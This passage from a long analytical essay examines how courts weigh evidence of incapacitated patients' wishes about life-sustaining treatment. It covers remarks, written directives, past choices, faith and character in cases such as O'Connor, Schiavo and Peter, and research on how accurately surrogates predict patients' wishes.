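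The majority also relied on the daughters' concessions. The daughters and Lampasso agreed that O'Connor had never talked about tube feeding or said she would refuse treatment even if refusing meant a painful death. When a lawyer asked Helen what her mother would choose in that case, Helen said she did not know, and Joan agreed.

This concession badly hurt the daughters' case, but it answered a question about a painful death, and the doctors disagreed about whether O'Connor's would be painful. Her own doctor expected extreme discomfort. The daughters' expert thought she would just become more lethargic and that drugs could relieve any pain, though he admitted, "I guess we don't know." Joan also testified that she had "no doubt" her mother would not want artificial means to prolong her life in her present situation.

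### How specific can a lay person be?

In dissent, Simons thought the majority demanded foresight that people do not have. O'Connor would have had to anticipate her condition, learn which treatments doctors might use, and decide that she preferred death to each of them. A tube through the nose and a tube through the abdomen involve different procedures and risks, and her own doctor had not decided which to use. Doctors also disagree about what "life support system" or "artificial means" covers. She had expressed her wishes, he wrote, "in the only terms familiar to her". A living will would not have helped, because the same general words would have been no more specific in writing.

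The majority replied that a patient need not name a precise condition or treatment, but judges could ask whether the conditions and procedures she had worried about were "qualitatively different" from the ones she now faced. O'Connor had mostly been reacting to people dying of cancer, but she was stable, free of pain and not terminally ill. The majority also made the comparison with wills that Rehnquist would later use in *Cruzan*. It did not require written proof, though, because that would be unfair to people who lack the skill to put their feelings on paper.

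Simons answered that the majority had given no test for a qualitative difference, so doctors would have to go to court to learn whether a remark was sufficient. He also pointed out that her clearest remark followed her own illness, not someone else's.

He was right about treatments. If a woman with twenty years' experience in a hospital speaks too generally about them, hardly any lay person will be specific enough. It is more reasonable to expect people to describe the conditions they have in mind, since nobody needs medical training to say "if I don't know who you are anymore" or "if I'm never going to wake up".

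O'Connor came close to doing this in 1967, when she talked about being unable to care for herself or make her own decisions. Both had happened by 1988. But she had already needed full-time care since her first stroke in July 1985, and nobody claimed that this care went against her wishes. Simons found it offensive that the majority used that fact against her daughters, but the fact does suggest that she did not mean dependence alone. She may have objected to machines in any condition, or only to machines that prolong dying, and nobody had asked her which.

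### A few remarks from a woman in her twenties

Terri Schiavo was 26 when her heart stopped in February 1990, and she never regained consciousness. In May 1998 her husband and guardian, Michael, asked a Florida court for permission to stop her tube feeding. Her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, opposed him. According to Quimbee's *In re The Guardianship of Theresa Marie Schiavo*, the guardian ad litem reported that Michael's testimony did not provide clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

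Judge George Greer of the Pinellas County Circuit Court tried the case in January 2000. Michael's brother and sister-in-law also testified. In his order of February 11, Greer relied on a few remarks Schiavo had made. When her grandmother was in intensive care, she told Michael that she would not want to live if she were a burden. After seeing people on life support on television, she told him she would not want a life like that. She told his brother at a funeral lunch that she would not want a machine to keep her alive. After a television film about a man in a coma, she told Michael's sister-in-law that she would want the tubes taken out. Greer found this evidence clear and convincing.

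An appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision in January 2001. Altenbernd (2001) acknowledged in *Guardianship of Schiavo* that Schiavo had been very young and very healthy, and that her remarks "were few and they were oral", but he thought they were enough when combined with other evidence about her. The law professor O. Carter Snead has argued that the Florida courts abandoned the clear-and-convincing standard in this case.

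The trial court also heard from Beverly Tyler, an expert who had studied the words Americans use when they talk about ending life support. She reported surveys in which most people said they would not want treatment to continue indefinitely without a reasonable basis for a cure. The appeal court doubted that this was very relevant, and the surveys contain nothing specific about Schiavo. But evidence about how people ordinarily talk might help a judge work out what a lay person meant by "machines".

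### Do the factors explain the results?

| Patient | What the patient said | Setting | Age when speaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Fox | Wanted none of this "extraordinary business" if his condition was hopeless | Formal discussions of the Quinlan case, and again shortly before his operation | About 80 to 83 | Clear and convincing |
| Nancy Jobes | Quinlan was only "existing"; would not want a respirator | Casual talk with friends, a cousin and her husband | About 15 to 24 | Not clear and convincing, but her family could decide |
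| Mary O'Connor | Using machinery was "monstrous"; never wanted life support | Conversations at work and with her daughters, often after an illness | About 56 to 73 | Not clear and convincing; the hospital could insert the tube |
| Terri Schiavo | Would not want to live on a machine or as a burden | A relative's illness, a funeral lunch and television programs | Twenties | Clear and convincing |

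Fox does well on all five factors, and he won. O'Connor does well on consistency, maturity and recency, since she made her last remark only months before her first stroke. She lost mainly because her remarks were not specific enough and the majority thought she had not been very thoughtful.

The factors do not explain why courts accepted Schiavo's remarks as proof but not Jobes's. Both women were young and healthy when they spoke, and both spoke casually, in response to other people's illnesses. If anything, the evidence of Jobes's wishes was stronger, since more people outside her husband's family had heard her and she had talked about a real patient in nearly the same condition she was later in.

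The outcomes depended partly on which judges weighed the remarks. In all four cases, the trial judge who heard the witnesses found clear and convincing evidence that the patient would refuse treatment. Florida's appeal court asked only whether Greer had enough evidence to reach his decision. The highest courts of New Jersey and New York weighed the remarks themselves. Simons objected that finding facts was the lower courts' job, but the majority answered in a footnote that whether evidence meets the standard is a question of law.

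The patients' medical condition seems to have mattered too. Fox, Jobes and Schiavo were in a vegetative state, and in each case the court found some way to let the treatment stop. O'Connor was conscious. Judge Hancock, who voted with the majority in her case but disliked New York's rule, wrote that he would have reached the same result under any reasonable standard, because she was awake, responsive and in no pain, and the feeding procedure was fairly routine. That suggests her remarks alone did not decide the case.

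New Jersey could also be strict about Jobes's remarks because its judges had another way to let her family decide. New York had no such alternative in 1988. Hancock thought the state needed one, since its rule required proof of what the patient would want at the moment of the decision. He called any finding on that a "calculated guess" because nobody can rule out that the patient had changed her mind.

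### Why hearsay rules rarely keep these remarks out

Each of these remarks reached the court through somebody else. Hearsay rules usually exclude such statements, mainly because lawyers cannot question the person who made them. If a witness testifies that a dead friend told him a truck had run a red light, nobody can ask the friend how clearly he saw the light or whether he remembered it correctly.

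In a footnote to *Conroy*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained that remarks about treatment can be admitted despite the hearsay rule because they fit an exception for statements about the speaker's existing state of mind. A woman who says "I don't want to be on a respirator" is expressing a wish, rather than describing an event she might have misperceived, and people generally know what they want when they say it. The footnote cites cases about wills, including one from 1910 that allowed a person's spoken statements as evidence of what he had planned to do with his property.

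The hearsay exception covers what a person wanted when she spoke. Whether she still wanted it years later must be inferred, and the five factors are supposed to help with that. The exception also does not cover reports of events. Simons complained, for instance, that the majority had described O'Connor as trying to sit up and roll over, although no witness had seen her do it. He considered this hearsay from a doctor who had seen her on one day.

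Some states treat a sufficiently formal spoken statement as equal to a document. A 1998 Florida statute on the Florida Senate's website allowed a "living will" to be a witnessed oral statement of the person's instructions about life-prolonging procedures. A comment after a television film has little in common with such a statement, and the appeal court did not treat Schiavo as having a living will.

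### What witnesses remember, and why

The state-of-mind exception does not protect against a witness who misremembers. Lampasso was describing conversations from as long as nineteen years earlier. People can often recall the gist of an old conversation but not the exact words. The gist is enough for some purposes, but how specific a remark was depends on its wording. Whether O'Connor said "machinery" or "treatment", and "not going to get better" or "dying", could make a large difference to whether her remark covered a feeding tube.

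Dates are also easy to get wrong, and they determine how long ago a remark was made and how mature the speaker was. Mary Schindler testified that her daughter Terri had been between 17 and 20 when she objected to ending Karen Quinlan's life support. After seeing newspaper reports from the time, she accepted that Terri might have been 11 or 12. Judges can get dates wrong too. Judge Greer discounted a friend's account of a 1982 conversation partly because she described Terri as speaking of Quinlan in the present tense, and he believed Quinlan had died years before, when she actually lived until 1985.

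A witness may also remember her own opinions better than the patient's. Holdsworth had told Jobes many times that she herself would not want to live like Quinlan. She recalled that Jobes had not disagreed, but could not say what Jobes thought. A less careful witness might have mistakenly reported that Jobes agreed.

Physical evidence can help here. Jobes's cousin carried a card refusing heroic measures if he suffered a massive injury, and he testified that Jobes had asked where he got it. His wife sent her one, and Jobes thanked them in a Christmas note. Nobody ever found Jobes's card, so nobody knows whether she filled it in. Its absence proves little, since people lose cards, but a signed card would have been better evidence than any of the conversations.

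Relatives preparing for court also search their memories of decades of conversations for anything the patient said about dying, and they naturally stop at the remarks that fit what they believe. They are unlikely to mention an evening when the patient admired an uncle who fought his illness to the end. The judge can therefore hear a one-sided selection even if every witness is truthful.

Each side also suspected the other of wanting Schiavo's money, a large malpractice award that paid for her care. Michael would inherit it if she died while they were married. If he divorced her first, her parents presumably would. Greer discounted these suspicions, and Altenbernd saw no evidence that either side was after the money. Altenbernd also noted that the people closest to a patient usually stand to inherit. A court that excluded every heir would lose the testimony of many of the people who knew the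 patient best.

Still, a possible motive is a reason to look for witnesses who do not share it. Fox's case was strong partly because nobody could suggest that his witnesses wanted anything except to see his wishes respected. In Schiavo's case, the remarks Greer relied on came from her husband, Michael, his brother and his sister-in-law. Her parents did not accept the rulings, and in 2001 they filed a suit accusing Michael of perjury about her wishes, according to a University of Miami timeline of the case. By October of that year, the appeal court was issuing its third opinion in what Altenbernd (2001), in *Schindler v. Schiavo*, called "a bitter dispute".

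Witnesses who admit things that hurt their own side deserve somewhat more trust. O'Connor's daughters could have said that their mother would refuse the tube even if death was painful, and nobody could have contradicted them. They did not, which makes the rest of what they reported easier to believe. The majority accepted their honesty and praised their motives, but still counted the concession against them.

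### What corroboration adds

How much additional witnesses add to the evidence depends on whether they heard separate remarks, even though several witnesses sound much more convincing than one.

Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that a patient would refuse treatment. That is odds of 1.5 to 1. A friend then reports a remark that people who would refuse are twice as likely to make as people who would accept. The judge multiplies the odds by two:

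1.5 × 2 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent

If three friends each report a separate remark of that strength, made on a different occasion, the judge multiplies by two three times:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or odds of 12 to 1, which is about 92 percent

Unlike a single remark, that is enough to exceed the 90 percent probability required if wrongly stopping treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

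If all three friends heard the remark at the same dinner, their agreement makes it much more likely that the patient said it, but she still said it only once. Say the judge puts the probability of refusal at 75 percent if she made the remark and 60 percent otherwise. If hearing one friend makes the judge 80 percent sure she made it, the probability of refusal is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60, or 72 percent. If hearing all three makes the judge practically certain, it rises to 75 percent. More guests from the same dinner could not raise it further just by confirming the remark, but they could help establish her exact words and whether she was joking.

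Remarks made on separate occasions aren't necessarily independent either. If the patient made all three remarks in the same week, while her father was dying, they may all reflect her distress at the time. Fox's remarks were more likely to be independent, because he spoke in 1976 and again about three years later, when the news coverage had presumably died down.

The same arithmetic helps explain the disagreement about O'Connor. The majority thought that nearly all older people say they do not want to be a burden. Suppose 88 percent of those who would refuse treatment say it, and so do 80 percent of those who would accept. The remark is then only 1.1 times as likely from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. Hearing it on three independent occasions would raise the probability that the person would refuse from 60 percent to only about 67 percent. Even that is too high,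 because someone who says it once probably says it often.

The majority was right that repeating a remark adds little evidence if everybody makes it, but it offered no evidence of how common O'Connor's remarks were. Older people may well say all the time that they do not want to be a burden. It is less obvious that people who would accept life support often call it "monstrous", or come home from the hospital and say they never want any. If people who would refuse life support are twice as likely to make such remarks as people who would accept it, then repeating them on separate occasions should have counted for a good deal.

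The probability also depends on how many friends the family's lawyer asked. Suppose each friend had a 20 percent chance of hearing such a remark if the patient would refuse, and a 10 percent chance if she would accept. Each friend who heard one doubles the odds that she would refuse, as before. Each friend who never heard one lowers those odds slightly, because the chances of hearing nothing are 80 and 90 percent. If the lawyer spoke to ten friends and only three had heard such a remark, the other seven reduce the odds from 12 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1, and the probability from 92 percent to 84. A judge who hears only from the three won't know about the other seven unless somebody asks how many people the lawyer spoke to.

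## What do written statements and past choices prove?

A written statement avoids some of the problems with remembered remarks. Its wording is fixed, so nobody has to work out years later whether Mary O'Connor said "machinery" or "treatment". A date shows how long ago the patient wrote it and how old she was. Her signature or handwriting is evidence that the views are her own and not a witness's faulty recollection. Writing also takes some effort, which suggests she gave the matter at least a little thought.

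In *Peter*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey called a living will "the best evidence" of a patient's wishes, using the term for a written statement that specifically explains her preferences about life-sustaining treatment. Many documents don't meet that description. A signature can also suggest more thought than the signer gave. Someone who signs a living will among a dozen hospital admission forms may have thought about such treatment less than Nancy Cruzan did in half an hour with her housemate.

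### What signatures and witnesses guard against

New Jersey had no law on living wills until 1991. The New Jersey Bioethics Commission's *New Jersey Advance Directives for Health Care and Declaration of Death Acts* reprints the 1991 law with a commentary on each section. A person must sign and date her directive in front of two adult witnesses, who attest that she is of sound mind and free of duress or undue influence. She can instead acknowledge it before a notary or a lawyer. No one she appoints to make decisions for her may be a witness.

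The signature makes forgery harder. If a dispute arises, the witnesses can say whether the signer seemed confused, or whether her son was standing over her. The person she appoints to make decisions about her care can't be a witness, so he can't vouch for the document that gives him that power. But her relatives, friends and doctor may all be witnesses, so someone who expects to inherit from her can still sign as one.

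Witnesses to an advance directive need not know what it contains, so their signatures do not show that the person who signed it understood it. A video of that person explaining the directive in their own words would be better evidence. New Jersey lets people add a video or audio recording to a written directive, but not use one in its place. One practical reason to require a document is that a nurse can check two signatures in a minute, while somebody has to watch and interpret a video.

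These formalities also give the document more force. Before 1991, a living will in New Jersey was one piece of evidence among others. Under the 1991 law, a patient's family and doctors must follow her instructions if the instructions are clear and unambiguous in the circumstances and she has no appointed representative.

### One clause and two patients

"No heroic measures" is as vague in writing as in conversation. Even a carefully drafted clause can leave a lot undecided. For example, a person who signs the Illinois living will refuses "death-delaying procedures" if they are in a terminal condition. Under the statutory definition quoted in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Murphy v. Gelman* (1990), the condition must be incurable and irreversible, death must be imminent, and the treatment must serve "only to prolong the dying process".

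Suppose a woman signs this at sixty. Ten years later she has lung cancer that has spread, her organs are failing, and she is on a ventilator. Her doctors expect her to die within days whatever they do. The clause covers her because the cancer is incurable, death is close, and the ventilator only prolongs her dying.

In another scenario, she develops severe, incurable dementia instead. She no longer recognizes her children, but she eats when someone feeds her and could live for years. She then catches pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it and return her to the condition she was in last week. The clause does not cover her. It also does not show that she would want the antibiotics, because nobody asked her about this situation when she signed.

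The Illinois court had to apply the same definition to a harder case. Sidney Greenspan, a 76-year-old man from Chicago, had a stroke in November 1984 and spent about the next five years in a vegetative state, fed through a tube. He had no living will, but the definition still covered him because the court had already adopted it for every surrogate who wanted to stop tube feeding. The trial judge refused to let Greenspan's guardian stop the feeding, partly because nobody had testified that Greenspan was about to die.

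The majority disagreed, holding that judges must assess whether death is imminent as if the tube were not there. Otherwise, death could never count as imminent while a treatment was delaying it. Without the tube, Greenspan would die within a week. Justice Ward dissented, replying that almost anyone would be close to death after a week without nourishment, as would many pneumonia patients without antibiotics.

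Ward's reading makes the clause useless against the treatments that delay death most effectively. But the majority's reading makes it harder to exclude the woman with dementia and pneumonia from the clause, although antibiotics that cure her pneumonia probably do more than prolong her dying. Someone who signed the form in 1985 could not have known which reading the court would choose.

Signing a living will might even have hurt Greenspan, because the Illinois law forbade stopping tube feeding under a living will if dehydration or starvation would be the only cause of death. The majority held that this restriction applied only to people who had signed one.

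### Unforeseen conditions and changes of mind

When a patient's directive does not fit her condition and she has no representative, New Jersey's 1991 law requires her doctor to consult her family or guardian and follow the directive's "terms, intent, and spirit". Anyone who departs from its specific terms must be able to point to something she did not foresee when she wrote it. This rule is sensible because it makes people identify what has changed, rather than just say that the patient would surely feel differently now.

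The patient may also have changed her mind, since preferences about treatment can shift over the years. In New Jersey, signing a directive requires capacity and witnesses, but a person can revoke one by telling a nurse or tearing it up. Even a patient who has lost capacity can suspend her directive, and if she clearly expresses a wish to go on living, that wish overrides what she wrote.

The New Jersey Bioethics Commission explains that most people use directives to limit treatment, so a patient who wants to cancel one probably wants treatment to continue. This fits the idea that wrongly ending a life is worse than wrongly prolonging one. But New Jersey law also lets people use a directive to request treatment. The commission's explanation does not justify letting a confused patient suspend that kind of directive, because she may lose treatment she once wanted.

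### Hilda Peter's power of attorney

Unlike the directives discussed so far, which give instructions about treatment, a proxy directive appoints a person to decide. The commission encourages people to combine the two but gives priority to the appointment, because written instructions are "static and inflexible" and a trusted person can respond to what actually happens.

Hilda Peter had worked at a New Jersey hospital for ten years. She began living with a close friend, Eberhard Johanning, in 1982. In 1983 she signed a power of attorney that let him consent to any treatment she might need and gave him "complete authority to manage and direct" her medical care. In October 1984 he found her collapsed on the kitchen floor. She was 65 and in a vegetative state when the court considered his request to remove her feeding tube.

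The patient's power of attorney did not mention ending life-sustaining treatment, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey said it would have been better if it had. But Johanning said she had told him to refuse such treatment in a situation like this. The court also relied on nine hearsay accounts of her views. One acquaintance recalled her saying in the summer of 1984 that she would never want life support, because she had seen too much of it at the hospital. Others remembered her saying that she did not want to linger like her mother, or that she would rather be dead than live like a vegetable. The court held that this evidence together was clear and convincing proof that she would have the tube removed.

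None of the remarks the court quoted mentioned a feeding tube. The New Jersey judges saw no evidence that Peter had ever distinguished tube feeding from other treatment, so they applied her general refusal of life support to it. In New York a year later, Mary O'Connor's daughters lost partly because of the same omission. The New Jersey approach is probably the better way to interpret people who do not know what doctors might do to them, though it is less obviously right for a hospital employee.

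It is harder to explain why the court accepted Peter's remarks when, on the same day, it found Nancy Jobes's too casual. Peter was older, had spoken more recently, and knew the subject from her job. The power of attorney presumably helped too, though it mainly proved that she trusted Johanning. Justice Handler, who agreed with the result, was more exact about its value. He thought the appointment and their friendship showed that she would have been "content" with the decision made for her. That is a weaker claim than saying she would have made the same decision herself, and it is much easier to prove.

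The court also told the state ombudsman to defer to a relative or friend whom a vegetative patient had clearly chosen, once two independent doctors had confirmed the patient's condition. Under that rule, the power of attorney might have been enough without the nine accounts. If Peter had not signed it, Johanning would have needed a court to appoint him her guardian, because he was not a relative.

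Justice O'Hern, the only dissenter, would have left the ombudsman's refusal in place. The ombudsman was at first convinced that Peter would not want to live this way, but by the appeal he argued that the evidence was insufficient. O'Hern thought the record gave the ombudsman enough basis for that view, and that courts should not normally replace an agency's judgment with their own.

### Cards, notes and unsigned forms

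A document that meets none of the legal formalities can still be evidence of a person's wishes. In *Conroy*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey said that a living will is relevant to a patient's intent whether or not it is legally binding.

Sometimes an informal document is enough by itself. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a nurse found a card in the purse of a woman who was unconscious after a car crash. The card identified her as a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood under any circumstances. She had signed it, but it was undated and unwitnessed. A doctor gave her blood anyway, probably saving her life. She sued him, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000. The doctor had argued that he could not know whether the card still reflected her wishes, but the judges said he had no evidence for his doubts. It helped that the card named one treatment and allowed no exceptions.

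Courts have also accepted electronic notes in disputes over property. In *In re Estate of Horton* (2018), the Michigan Court of Appeals accepted a note that a young man had typed in a phone app as his will. He had typed his name at the end rather than signing by hand, and had left a handwritten journal entry saying where to find the note. Michigan law lets a court overlook the usual formalities if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person meant the document to be a will.

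The wording and date of an email about medical treatment are usually certain, and the account it came from is good evidence of who wrote it. What the writer meant is less clear. A woman who emails her brother "please never let them do that to me" after visiting their aunt may be giving him an instruction, or she may just be upset. If she is just upset, the email reliably records her words but is no better evidence of her wishes than a casual remark.

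A man who filled in every answer on a living will but didn't sign it had clearly thought about the questions. He may have left it unsigned because he had second thoughts or because he didn't have two witnesses available. Anyone who relies on the form should find out whether he ever mentioned it again.

Some letters are only written testimony. In Greenspan's case, the parties agreed to admit a letter from his former rabbi, who believed that Greenspan would not wish to exist in his condition. Because Greenspan did not write the letter, it recorded only the rabbi's words and opinions.

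### How many people leave a document

Footnotes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) cite figures from the 1980s on how many people had recorded or discussed their treatment wishes. In a 1982 poll, 23 percent of respondents said they had put treatment instructions in writing. In a 1988 survey, 15 percent had filled out a living will, while 56 percent had told relatives what they wanted if they fell into an irreversible coma. Another estimate found that only 9 percent of Americans had advance directives.

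The share has grown since then, though probably by less than the publicity about these cases might suggest. *Approximately One in Three US Adults Completes Any Type of Advance Directive for End-of-Life Care* (Yadav, Gabler and colleagues, 2017) combined 150 studies published between 2011 and 2016 and found that 36.7 percent of adults had some kind of directive and 29.3 percent had a living will.

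Most people have no directive, so lacking one is weak evidence of what a person wants. Justice Brennan noted that many people think they are unlikely to become permanently unconscious, dislike thinking about it, or do not know that living wills exist. Even Missouri's living-will law provided that the lack of a document did not imply a wish for treatment.

The lack of a living will is only weak evidence that a patient would accept treatment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70 percent of people who would refuse treatment have no living will, compared with 80 percent of those who would accept it. If a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a patient would refuse, learning that she has no living will should lower that to about 57 percent.

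### What earlier medical choices show

If a patient left no document, her past decisions may help. The court in *Conroy* said that a surrogate could infer a patient's intent from a "consistent pattern of conduct" in decisions about her own medical care. Choices have one advantage over remarks, because they usually require the patient to give something up. A woman who turns down an operation gives up its possible benefits, which she doesn't do by saying "no operations for me" over dinner.

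But people make medical choices for many reasons. A man may stop going to dialysis because he can't afford the trips. A woman who hasn't seen a doctor in forty years may have stayed away out of habit and have no objection to medicine. A father may agree to another round of chemotherapy because his children beg him to. None of these choices shows much about what the person would decide without the expense, the habit or the pressure.

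The stakes may also have been different. Claire Conroy stayed out of the hospital when she had pneumonia, and she recovered at home. If she expected to recover, she was not choosing between the hospital and death, so her choice is weak evidence about whether she would have refused a feeding tube that she needed to stay alive. The amputation she never had is no better evidence, because her nephew refused it, and counting his refusal separately would count his opinion twice.

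Consent to treatment can also mislead. Many people accept a ventilator for a few days after surgery because they expect to come off it, but they would not necessarily accept one for ten years.

A past choice is strongest as evidence when the person knew what was at stake and faced nearly the same decision. In *Murphy v. Gelman*, the Illinois Supreme Court cited its 1965 decision about a woman named Brooks, who had steadfastly refused blood transfusions on religious grounds while she was capable. The court had held that a conservator could not force a transfusion on her when her capacity was in doubt. Her earlier refusals were direct evidence of her view of transfusions.

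A person's reaction to the deaths of relatives is less direct evidence, but it can still be useful. The New Jersey judges thought Conroy's guardian should have asked how she responded when her sisters fell ill and died. If she had pressed the doctors to keep a dying sister on a machine, that would have been a reason to doubt her nephew's account. But people who decide for a relative may be following the relative's wishes or avoiding a quarrel with the family, so it helps to ask what they said afterwards and whether they regretted the decision.

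### What belonging to a faith shows

Conroy was a Roman Catholic. At her trial, Joseph Kukura, a priest who taught Christian ethics, explained that her church allows patients to give up "extraordinary" treatment, including treatment that is excessively burdensome or offers no hope of benefit. He considered her feeding tube extraordinary and thought removing it would be moral.

Kukura's testimony removed one possible reason to think Conroy would have kept the tube. It did little to show that she would have refused it, because a Catholic can follow this teaching faithfully and choose either way. The Supreme Court of New Jersey still wanted to know what her own religious beliefs had been.

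A religious prohibition is better evidence, provided that the patient accepted it. People may belong to a faith because of family, marriage or friendship, and they often reject particular doctrines. Many Catholics, for example, use contraception, which their church forbids. A surrogate who knows only that a patient was a Jehovah's Witness has a good reason to ask about blood transfusions, but still needs to find out whether the patient carried a card refusing blood, had refused it before or had drifted away from the congregation.

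Greenspan's rabbi was useful in a different way, because he wrote more about Greenspan than about Judaism. Greenspan had been president of the congregation, and the two had long conversations every week between 1964 and 1966. The main weakness of this evidence is its age, since the conversations ended about eighteen years before the stroke.

### Can a surrogate infer a decision from character?

Dorothy Longeway, a 76-year-old woman in Illinois, had lost consciousness after a series of strokes and lived on a feeding tube. Her daughter, Bonnie Keiner, wanted to stop the tube feeding. Keiner said her mother had indicated several times that she did not want a machine to keep her alive and would rather die naturally than linger. The trial court dismissed the request without hearing the evidence.

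The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that dismissal in *In re Estate of Longeway* (1989). The majority rejected the rule New York's highest court had recently adopted in O'Connor's case, that judges must look only for a wish the patient actually expressed. It held that a surrogate should look first for an explicit statement about the treatment and, if there is no clear one, rely on the patient's values: her religious and moral views, her goals, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and death. It told the trial court to admit any reliable and relevant evidence of what Longeway would have wanted.

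Illinois still required clear and convincing evidence and a judge's approval of the decision. The patient also had to be terminally ill and either vegetative or irreversibly comatose, and two doctors had to agree with the attending physician's diagnosis.

In *Longeway*, Ward objected to more than the quality of the evidence. Like Judge Robertson in Missouri's *Cruzan* decision, he argued that the right to refuse treatment depends on the ability to make an informed decision. An unconscious patient lacks that ability, so in Ward's view a surrogate who claims to exercise her right is making his own choice. This is a serious objection to treating the decision as the patient's, but like Robertson's argument, it would also count against living wills.

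In practice, the same trait can also support opposite choices. An independent woman might refuse a feeding tube because she would hate to depend on others, or insist on one because she has never given up on anything. Greenspan's family and friends described him as loving, active and involved in his community. A judge can infer very little from that description, because it fits many people who would want every treatment available just as well.

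Evidence of a person's character is more useful when it comes from a choice that required them to give something up. If a man moved out of his daughter's comfortable house into a cold apartment because he could not bear being looked after, independence mattered more to him than comfort.

Even so, Illinois had the better rule about which evidence to consider. New York's rule gave the least protection to people who had strong convictions but never talked about feeding tubes. Neither Illinois case settled whether character alone can ever be clear and convincing proof, because both patients had also said something relevant. Greenspan had told a daughter that he would not want to live like Karen Quinlan. On the day of his stroke, he also told an employee that he would never want to be on life support, but doctors had diagnosed him with dementia the year before, which makes that remark less reliable.

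Evidence of his values could help most here. If he had said much the same thing for decades and lived accordingly, a judge could be more confident that his last remark reflected a settled view rather than his illness.

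## How often do relatives and earlier statements get the person's wishes right?

Courts relied heavily on what relatives told them but could not verify it. Researchers can partly test relatives' accuracy by asking patients who can still answer for themselves.

### The usual experiment

To measure how well relatives and friends predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a capable patient and ask which treatments the patient would want. In one scenario, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. A relative or friend then predicts the patient's answers without knowing them. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's answers.

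*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 of these studies. They covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90 percent of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

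On these figures, an agent the patient chose is no more likely than other relatives to know what the patient wanted. This casts doubt on one reason the California Supreme Court gave for requiring more proof from Robert Wendland's wife, which was that he had never appointed her.

Researchers still rely on the 68 percent figure from the 2006 review. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites that review for the claim that surrogates are wrong in a third of cases or more. The newest review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), covers only research related to dementia. Surrogates' median accuracy across its studies is 71 percent, and about half of the studies fall between 64 and 75 percent. The two reviews roughly agree, although the newer figure is less exact because it gives a study of 14 pairs as much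 weight as one of 2,750, and because some of the studies asked about values instead of treatments.

### How much of this is chance?

A surrogate can be right without knowing anything about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a separate study despite its title, 200 patients and their surrogates considered four decisions about treating a stroke. One was whether to take a clot-dissolving drug or have no treatment at all:

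| | Patient would accept | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96 percent, but someone who predicted acceptance every time would have been right in 195.

Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

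*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions do no better than chance. Here 97.5 percent of patients would accept the drug, and surrogates predicted acceptance in 97.5 percent of cases. If the answers and predictions were unrelated, they would still match in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 of cases, or about 95.1 percent. They actually matched in 96 percent, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across all four decisions the raw agreement was 76.5 percent, but kappa never exceeded 0.18, and for one decision it was slightly below zero.

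When nearly all patients give the same answer, a low kappa can make surrogates look less accurate than they were. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates recognized one of them, so this scenario barely tested whether surrogates can recognize an unusual patient.

Larger studies raise the same doubt. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, compared the predictions of surrogates for 401 older outpatients with a method that always predicted the most common answer. The method did as well as the surrogates. This matters because a judge could get the most common answer from a survey, while the legal reason for consulting relatives is largely to protect patients who are unlike most people.

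### Why accuracy depends on the scenario

Predictions are easy when almost everybody agrees. In Smucker's study, surrogates were up to 99 percent accurate about treatment in the patient's current health, according to Clayton and colleagues. Their review also includes studies in which accuracy differed a great deal between scenarios:

| Pairs in the study | More accurate for | Less accurate for |
|---|---|---|
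| 2,750 | Cognitive impairment (87%) | Pain (74%) |
| 235 | Severe dementia (71%) | Stroke (36%) |
| 60 | Current health (51%) | Cancer (30%) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different questionnaires. A surrogate guessing at random would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only one time in five on a question with five possible answers. *Family decision making at end of life* (2006), a review of 51 studies, found that surrogates were more accurate in extreme scenarios and when they had to choose an answer.

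Many of the disputed court cases were not extreme in this sense. Michael Martin and Robert Wendland were awake and badly disabled but not dying, and people often disagree about whether they would want treatment in that condition. In such cases a relative's prediction is probably right less than 68 percent of the time, but it is more useful because the judge cannot rely on what nearly everyone would want.

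The figures suggest roughly how much a relative's prediction should move a judge when no other evidence supports it. Suppose a surrogate is right 68 percent of the time, both about patients who would refuse treatment and about patients who would accept it. The surrogate is then about 2.1 times (0.68 / 0.32) as likely to predict refusal for a patient who would refuse as for one who would accept. That prediction would raise a 60 percent probability of refusal to about 76 percent. An unsupported statement such as "I just know she would hate this" should shift the judge's estimate by no more than about that much. Most relatives in court also report remarks and past choices, which a judge can assess separately.

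### Do directives and conversations help?

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomized trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, most of them spouses or children. Each surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. The researchers assigned the pairs at random to five groups:

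- The surrogate made the predictions without any directive.
- The surrogate first read a directive in which the patient had answered questions about specific scenarios.
- The surrogate read the same kind of directive and discussed it with the patient.
- The surrogate read a directive about the patient's general values.
- The surrogate read a directive about values and discussed it with the patient.

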